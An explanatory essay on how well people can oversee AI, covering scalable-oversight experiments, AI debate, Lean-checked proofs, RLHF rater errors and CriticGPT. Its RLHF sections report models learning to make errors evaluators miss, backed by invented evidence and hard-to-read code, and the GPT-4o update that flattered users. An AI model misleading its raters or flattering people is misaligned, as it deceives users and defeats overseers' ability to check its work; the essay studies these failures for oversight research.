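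None of the experiments tested the second criticism, but the Delaware lawyers' case is an example of it. Their firm's review policy did not stop a false brief but did protect the firm from a sanction. Green's demand for evidence would be a useful addition to Article 14. The article already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A provider could support its claim to meet that requirement by measuring overseers' catch rate and false-alarm rate in tests with realistic errors, and the postponement leaves a year to start.

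One argument for keeping a person in charge is accountability. A named person who can reverse a decision can also explain it and face consequences for approving it carelessly, as lawyers do when they sign a brief. This argument weakens if the person had no realistic chance of catching the error. Punishing an overseer for missing an error that most of their colleagues would also have missed does little to prevent further errors.

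People also have information that a system lacks. Several of the Greek teachers wrote that a fair mark may depend on a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. One mentioned a girl who would be "married off at 12" if she had to repeat a year. An override based on such information is quite different from a second opinion on the same exercise, and is valuable even when the AI is the better marker. An employer could ask overseers to record what information they had that the system lacked, to help distinguish these overrides from second opinions.

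A right of appeal addresses a different weakness by changing which decisions a person reviews. Suppose 50 of 1,000 automated decisions are wrong, and half of the people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 5% of the rest. About a third of the appeals will then concern real errors, compared with one in twenty of all decisions. This gives the reviewer good reason to look closely, and the person appealing may bring new facts. Appeals are also likely to catch the harsh marks that teachers were more inclined to accept from an AI, but not many generous ones, since few students complain that their mark is too high. Nor can appeals help someone who doesn't realise that the decision was wrong.

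## Non-experts judging answers to expert questions

People without the relevant training can't check a model's answer by redoing the work the way an expert could, and as models improve, more of the people checking them will be in that position. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. To test such a method, they need questions that the supervisor can't answer but someone else can.

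### The sandwiching test

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching, which uses a model that knows more about a subject than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. A method that passed many such tests might still work later, when no expert knows enough to do the scoring.

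*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys took the place of experts. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering school, university and professional subjects. Another five answered questions from QuALITY about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

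| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model beat the model's best score by about ten points, which suggested that non-experts working with a model could do better than the model alone. But each column is based on only four people. The researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored above 80% alone and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which would not be possible for someone supervising a model that knows more than they do.

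Participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80% when they had the model, roughly in line with their accuracy. But on the 84 exam questions where the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, only 81% of the answers were right. Those answers included about 16 of the 22 errors on the whole set, so someone who rechecked only the less confident answers would have missed most of the errors.

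### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, but it does suggest that cross-examining the model was not the main reason for the gain. Recchia and colleagues think many participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

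A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they would need to know about 43% of the answers. If they kept those and copied the model on the rest, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%. The actual figure was 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, since the model probably does worse than average on questions that people find hard. Still, people could have achieved most of the gain without detecting any errors in the model's answers.

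This strategy works because people and the model are right on different questions, and it stops working as the model improves on the questions people can answer. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time, while people are right on 90% of the answers they think they know. If people use their own answers on 43% of questions and copy the model's on the rest, they will score about 93%, less than the model alone. They will also miss all of the model's errors on the questions where they copy it.

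The strategy can't explain the gain on the story questions, because none of the participants knew the stories. They could check the model against the text by asking it for a quotation that contained the answer and searching the story for it, or by looking for a term the model had mentioned, such as "radium gun". This part of the original result still holds after the reanalysis.

### Questions that people can't answer themselves

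Recchia and colleagues wanted questions that participants could not answer from memory, so they asked about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language based on formal logic. Each question had two possible answers. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read model-written arguments for each answer.

The model alone scored 75%. People who used it scored 69%, which was reliably worse than the model's score. People who also saw the two arguments scored 73%, which was not reliably worse. The average participant who discussed the model's answers with it would therefore have done better by copying them.

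The extended version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that people were right 55% of the time before using the model, barely better than chance. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but the overall benefit was too small to be reliable.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong when the researchers asked it directly, and 72 of them answered that question correctly, a catch rate of 38%. The overall scores imply that people rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. This overstates how well participants caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, leaving no error to catch.

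In 40 other cases, people got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by asking about it in several ways. Like the consistency checks on repeated answers, this approach fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the preliminary experiment had no outside source to consult. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK could search the web. They earned $17.50 per question and judged 48 questions over several weeks.

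For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Roughly half of the participants, the guided group, also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

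One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku* on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream". Its list of questions began with what each word means.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who read its answer and did research | 74% |
| People who also had the list of questions | 73% |
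| Ten people with web search and no AI | 73% |

Participants spent about 1,700 hours on research, if they used the suggested time, and were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4. Bonuses made little difference. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for most of the questions they got right, but those without the list still averaged 74%.

Scores varied widely among the ten people who had only web search. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. So at least some people could find most of the answers online. Ten people are too few to tell whether seeing GPT-4's answer first held back equally good researchers in the other groups.

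### Growing more confident in wrong answers

After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They responded somewhat to the evidence, as the odds they gave its answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. But good research should lower confidence in wrong answers on average, even if it sometimes turns up misleading evidence.

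Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Participants' explanations show how this could happen. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. But finding no contradiction means little if the search would seldom find one even when the answer is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search finds nothing against 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Finding nothing should then raise confidence only from 75% to 77%.

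The list of questions may have made this worse. For GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert find the error. Someone who followed the other suggestions could spend 20 minutes confirming true details in a wrong answer. One participant checked whether each point agreed with the AI, found that it did, and became more confident.

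Confirmation bias is probably only part of the explanation. Another participant couldn't understand the legal question even after researching it, and chose the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Given what this person knew, that was a reasonable choice, like that of a patient who follows a chatbot's advice on symptoms they can't assess. The experiment can't distinguish people who misread the evidence from people who couldn't use it and relied on the AI's record, but neither group provides any oversight.

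Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested two simple kinds of help on questions with two possible answers, and did not test multi-round debate. Expert judges, easier checks or better research questions might have produced a benefit. The result for the list they tested is still fairly firm, since the published averages and spreads suggest that its effect on accuracy on these questions was between a three-point drop and a one-point rise.

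### How a debate works

Participants who searched for evidence against GPT-4's answer had to find it themselves. In a debate, a second model has the job of finding it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a version of it with human judges, using the same collection of stories as Bowman and colleagues. It went as follows:

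1. The researchers chose a question about a science-fiction story, with one right answer and one tempting wong answer.
2. They assigned each answer to a copy of GPT-4 Turbo. Both copies had the story, but the judge did not.
3. The two copies each wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text.
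4. Each copy read the other's argument and wrote a reply, for three rounds in all.
5. The judge read the transcript and stated how likely each answer was to be right.

Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and answers. People who can read the whole story get about 89% of such questions right, so the judges did almost as well after a debate. An accuracy of 88% corresponds to a d′ (the measure used for reviewers in earlier sections) of about 2.3 if judges do equally well whichever answer is right.

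The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge can question the model but hears no opposing side. Judges scored 78% in this setup.

Judges could also tell which of their verdicts to trust. In debates, they gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. The most common reason for a wrong verdict was that the model defending the right answer had picked weak quotations.

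### Is the truth easier to defend?

Debate depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The restaurant question from the opening section shows why this might be true. A model that defends Chateau West as a cheap restaurant has to explain away the listed price tier, while its opponent only has to quote that tier, and the judge doesn't need to know anything about restaurants in Nashville.

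Khan and colleagues found some support for this assumption. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as the researchers made them more persuasive overall. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive.

But the setup of these debates helped the honest side a great deal. The judges lacked only the text, and they could trust the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotations, a model defending the wrong answer could make up its own version of the story, and the judge would have no way to find out. An argument can also be too long or technical for the honest side to show a layperson where it goes wrong. A surgeon may see at once why a treatment would be dangerous but struggle to prove it to a layperson in 150 words.

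Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of subjects, including mathematics, logic and science. Their judges were weaker language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human judges. On every task, debate worked better than a single adviser who was assigned an answer to argue for. It also clearly improved on a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it helped little or not at all when everyone had the same information.

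They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as an ordinary chatbot does. The AI judges found the adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. In a debate, the judges were much better at noticing when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer, but slightly worse at accepting its right answers.

### Newer debates with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge claims about the disease. In the debates, copies of GPT-4o argued each side and cited reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when they consulted a single AI adviser instead.

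The single adviser did most harm by talking people out of right answers. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer. After a debate, people with mainstream views kept a right answer about 87% of the time. A debate always includes someone defending the right answer, and that alone may have kept them from switching.

Debate also improved the fit between people's confidence and their accuracy. The study measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.335 with a single adviser and 0.231 after a debate. Saying "50%" every time would score 0.25, so people did worse than that with a single adviser and only slightly better after a debate.

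*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and newest of these studies with human judges. The team ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged the debate, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people with a single adviser.

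The gain of 16 points overstates how well the judges did. They started at 41%, below chance, because so many held false beliefs, and guessing at random would have raised their score to 50%. The published percentages imply that about 92 people took part in this version of the debate. With so few, their final score of 57.6% is not reliably better than chance, and its lead over the single adviser's 48.8% could be luck. The study does show that debate moved people away from false beliefs more often than from true ones.

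| Study | Without help, or before it | With one adviser | After a debate | d′ after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 2.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41–51% | 49% | 58% | 0.4 |

The studies differed too much in subject matter and participants for a strict comparison, but the best result came from the one where software had verified the quotations. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, the judge had to rely on the two models for the facts. High confidence was also a less reliable sign of a correct answer in those debates. Only slightly more than a quarter of the judges were at least 85% confident, and 75% of them were right.

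Carro and colleagues raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3% by pooling people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing to what they had gained from reading it.

The same researchers found a hint that correct answers do not always have the advantage. They set up panels of three copies of one AI judge and gave some copies false beliefs. Outvoted judges abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. The difference between right and wrong judges may be due to chance, and AI judges with implanted beliefs may behave quite differently from people.

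All three studies compared debate with an adviser that was wrong half the time, which is a weak baseline. For someone who already has a good chatbot, the relevant comparison is with simply consulting a leading model that chooses its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people using debate or any such method had done better than people who did that.

Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, and debate judges pick the right side 88% of the time. If the judges decided the final answers, they would correct 44 of the 50 errors but overturn 114 right answers, and accuracy would fall from 95% to 88%. They would be more useful for choosing which answers an expert should check. An expert who checked only the 158 answers the judges ruled against would see 44 of the 50 errors. This assumes that judges do as well on a model's real mistakes as on wrong answers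 that researchers selected.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Judges in the story debates could rely on quotations because software had compared them with the text. In mathematics, software can check the whole argument. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and no matter how persuasive the proof sounds. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math".

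Judging such answers has become important because AI now produces proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026, and that its models had worked for an average of three hours per result. Some of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

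Lean guarantees that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, but not that it is the theorem the author had in mind. Lean's manual warns that the check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches the intended meaning. Lecture notes from MIT call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave managing it to people.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. If an AI wrote a definition of "colouring" that left out the condition about neighbours, the theorem would become trivial and Lean would accept a very short proof. An impossible assumption also makes a theorem trivial. Any claim about even prime numbers greater than 2 is formally true, because there are no such numbers. In both cases Lean would have checked the proof correctly, and only a person who read the definitions and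 assumptions would notice the problem.

Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture on turning ordinary mathematics into Lean code, distinguishes translating a statement from translating its proof. An AI can use any approach in the proof, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. But Lean can accept a mistranslated statement, and the lecture warns that a green checkmark may then "certify the wrong theorem".

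Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but covers less than the paper. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the full result. OpenAI had not claimed that it had, but a reader could wrongly assume so because the paper came with Lean code.

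According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. In December, OpenAI released six papers on the conjecture and a Lean proof of a single counterexample, which is enough to disprove it. Lean accepted the proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers go further and state that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

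A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem still holds, even if the Lean proof takes a different route. But mathematicians who want to understand the result or reuse its method will read the written version, which Lean has not checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every ambiguous mathematical text. This result concerns the worst case, and most statements are much easier to translate, but it gives people a reason to keep reading the formal statements.

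The checker itself can have faults. Xena mentions a past bug in Lean's kernel that affected its ability to rule out false theorems. It also recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. Software can do part of this testing, such as listing steps the author left unproved and axioms added to the usual ones.

The part a person still has to check is usually far shorter than the proof, but checking it takes an expert. Someone who doesn't know what a smooth structure is can't tell whether a file defines one correctly, and has to trust mathematicians who have read it. Even mathematicians do this outside their own fields. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". It is still better than trusting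 a chatbot's word, because any expert can read the same statement and point out a mistake in it.

Most questions that non-experts ask a model have no formal version that software could check. For example, whether a court would admit a piece of evidence depends on how judges read the exceptions to a rule, and nobody has written those readings down as axioms. Even in Lojban, a language with a formal grammar, software can confirm that a sentence is grammatical, but not that it means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry."

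## Human raters whose judgements train the model

AI companies pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model on the ratings, so a mistake that raters make often enough can affect every later user. When a patient or a debate judge accepts a wrong answer, the harm is usually limited to that question.

### How ratings become a training target

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works in four steps:

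1. Raters compare answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, which is much cheaper than asking a person every time.
3. The language model writes many new answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that score well.
4. The raters' mistakes become part of the target, because the reward model learned from their bad choices as well as their good ones.

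Suppose a model does not know the answers to 100 questions. For each one, raters compare "I don't know" with a confident invented answer. Anyone can see that "I don't know" is unhelpful. The raters recognise 40 of the inventions and prefer "I don't know" in those cases, but they miss the other 60 and prefer the invention. Reward models usually turn such preferences into scores r with the formula

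$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters prefer the invented answer 60% of the time, it scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that maximised its score would then invent an answer to all 100 questions, even though the raters had caught 40 of the errors.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. With the standard penalty at weight β, full training multiplies the odds of an invented answer by e^(0.41/β). If β = 0.1, a model that initially invented half its answers would end up inventing about 98% of them.

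More careful raters make a difference only past a certain point. If they catch a share c of wrong answers, and the model has a probability p of being right, a confident answer beats "I don't know" in 1 − c(1 − p) of comparisons. Answering therefore earns the higher score whenever

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{2c}$$

Raters who catch every error would teach the model to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Raters who catch 60% of errors would teach it to answer when it is more than 17% likely to be right. If raters catch half or fewer, the model would learn to always guess, as it would on a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining. The professionals in the earlier studies of patient messages and video scores caught between a quarter and a half of the errors.

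### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They used two small models, one that chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another that wrote Python programs to solve competition-style problems.

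The researchers then asked people to judge each model's work from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages. They had three minutes per question and could consult the text. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

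These evaluators did not supply the ratings used in training. For the passages, one reward model was trained on judgements collected in Khan and colleagues' research on debate, and another on judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This stood in for human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

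| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the reward based on similar questions, evaluators were wrong more often than chance after training, although this counts "not sure" as a rejection. They did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

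For the reward based on general preferences, a rough estimate of the evaluators' d′ falls from about 0.5 to 0.1, assuming the model was right half the time both before and after training. The evaluators had therefore become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, as well as more willing to accept answers.

The evaluators' explanations and the programs show some of the reasons. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the evaluator rejected the earlier model's program but not the trained model's, although the earlier model's passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The earlier model's program was divided into clear parts, so its mistake was easy to find, while the trained model's used nested loops that were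 hard to follow. On the passages, the earlier model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. The trained model argued consistently and supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics.

### Errors that this reviewer does not notice

RLHF can train a model to make errors that raters are likely to miss, even if no one intends it, because raters score an answer higher when they miss its errors than when they catch them. A model that simply invents a coffee shop in a small town has not adapted the error in this way to what a traveller is likely to look up.

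Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 errors. Half of the errors are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 10%. Overall, they catch 50 and miss 50. If training replaces all the obvious errors with right answers, the catch rate falls to 10%, but only 45 errors get through. If training instead makes the obvious errors subtle, the catch rate also falls to 10%, but 90 errors get through. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, so a catch rate measured before training would not predict either change.

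Wen and colleagues' results look more like the harmful case. They calculated the share of wrong answers that raters accepted using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to training fixing the easy errors. Developers who spot-check a few answers may miss the same mistakes as the raters.

The researchers also trained models with rewards for actual correctness, using the answer key for the passages and all the benchmark's tests for the programs. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

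### Did the experiment resemble real training?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the passage task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut each one to 482 before giving it to the model during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. Under those conditions, training could reward only arguments that sounded good, not correct answers.

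They re-ran the version with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but left text out again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original version. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it can't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original version.

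Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so their result doesn't show whether the model's remaining errors are harder to catch. A model that is right 72% of the time may still have become more convincing when it is wrong.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long sources. But a rater with three minutes and the passage can at least look up a quotation. The reward model was given neither the passage nor the software-verified quotations that judges had in Khan and colleagues' debates.

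The programming result is less vulnerable to criticism. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that people miss more errors after a model is trained on a reward that tracks correctness poorly. It is much weaker evidence about how often commercial training has this effect, especially since both models were tiny by current standards.

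### Helping raters with a model's critiques

One response is to help raters catch more errors. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found far more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise computer code. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but the function only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass.

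In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors, from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, then looked for problems. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than contractors working alone, but it also reported many more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critique, and could edit it, caught about as many hidden bugs as CriticGPT alone. They contributed mainly by deleting some of its false claims rather than by finding errors, so they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, though still more than unaided contractors.

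Deliberately hidden bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own, so the researchers also used errors that raters had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Contractors preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to unaided human critiques 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided human ones 63% of the time. These preferences are an imperfect measure because they depend on the raters' judgement, which the tool was meant to improve.

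McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without its usual search for the best of many possible critiques, on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only flagged answers. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, so raters using it would have found as many bad answers as unaided second raters, with a quarter as many reviews.

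In the most direct test of rater accuracy, the critiques did not reliably help. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and could not run the code. The researchers generated many attempts to find a correct solution but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique, so more computation might have produced better critiques.

False criticisms can also make ratings worse. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about bugs that CriticGPT invented. If those mistakes follow a pattern, a model trained on the ratings can learn it. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, so they could not show whether catching more bugs would have led to a better model.

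### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Ordinary users' approval helped to produce an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

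Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by agreeing with or flattering people instead of giving them a better answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". For example, a rater may like being told they are right, as many users do.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although a thumbs-down often indicates a real problem, a thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may be pleased to hear that the decision is brave but have no way of knowing whether it is good. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the resulting answers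 "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. The company also gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. The users seemed to like the update. That trial could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one, because it measured success by users' approval, which was also part of the training target.

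Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its results with users were good, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

OpenAI changed several things at once, did not publish measurements of each change's effect, and called its explanation an early assessment. Chandna and colleagues also stress that users' feedback differs from that of paid raters, whom a company can train, supervise and give time to check. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on users' approval than against RLHF in general.

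### Who or what grades the model now

Developers no longer have to rely on general preferences alone. In 2025, OpenAI described combining several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety, following the company's written principles, and being liked by users. By late 2026, developers could use expert raters, written rubrics, automatic checks and AI graders. These methods differ in how much they depend on non-experts' judgement.

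Expert raters replace non-experts on questions in their own field. A doctor is more likely than a layperson to notice that a reply about a headache leaves out meningitis. But experts also miss errors, and a modest improvement in the catch rate may not be enough to discourage guessing. In the simple model above, raising the catch rate from 30% to 45% would still reward the AI for guessing every time, while raising it from 45% to 60% would teach the AI to abstain when it had little chance of being right.

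A rubric lists what a good answer must include or avoid. A doctor might specify that a reply to someone with a severe headache and a stiff neck must recommend emergency care. A non-expert or an AI model can then check for that advice without knowing why it matters. The doctor makes the medical judgement when writing the rubric, and can take more time over it than a rater comparing two replies. Rubrics help catch omissions, which readers often overlook. They are less useful against invented details that the doctor did not anticipate, unless the grader also checks the facts.

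When answers can be checked automatically, software can replace human graders by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution, running a program's tests or checking a formal proof. But someone still has to write the tests or the formal statement. Wen and colleagues trained models on programming problems with two automatic rewards. The reward based on two easy tests produced programs that fooled evaluators, while the reward based on the full set, an average of 34 tests per problem, improved accuracy.

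A model that learns to give right answers may also not learn to explain them. In the version of the passage task that rewarded only correct choices, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". This matters for non-experts, who still read the model's answers even if they are left out of its training.

AI graders do the work of human raters but still depend on people's decisions about what counts as a good answer. CriticGPT, for instance, learned from contractors' ratings of critiques. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment and describes a newer reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs. OpenAI trains this reviewer separately from the automated checks that grade its coding models during training. False alarms matter less in those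 checks because no programmer has to read them, and the checks can use extra information about the task.

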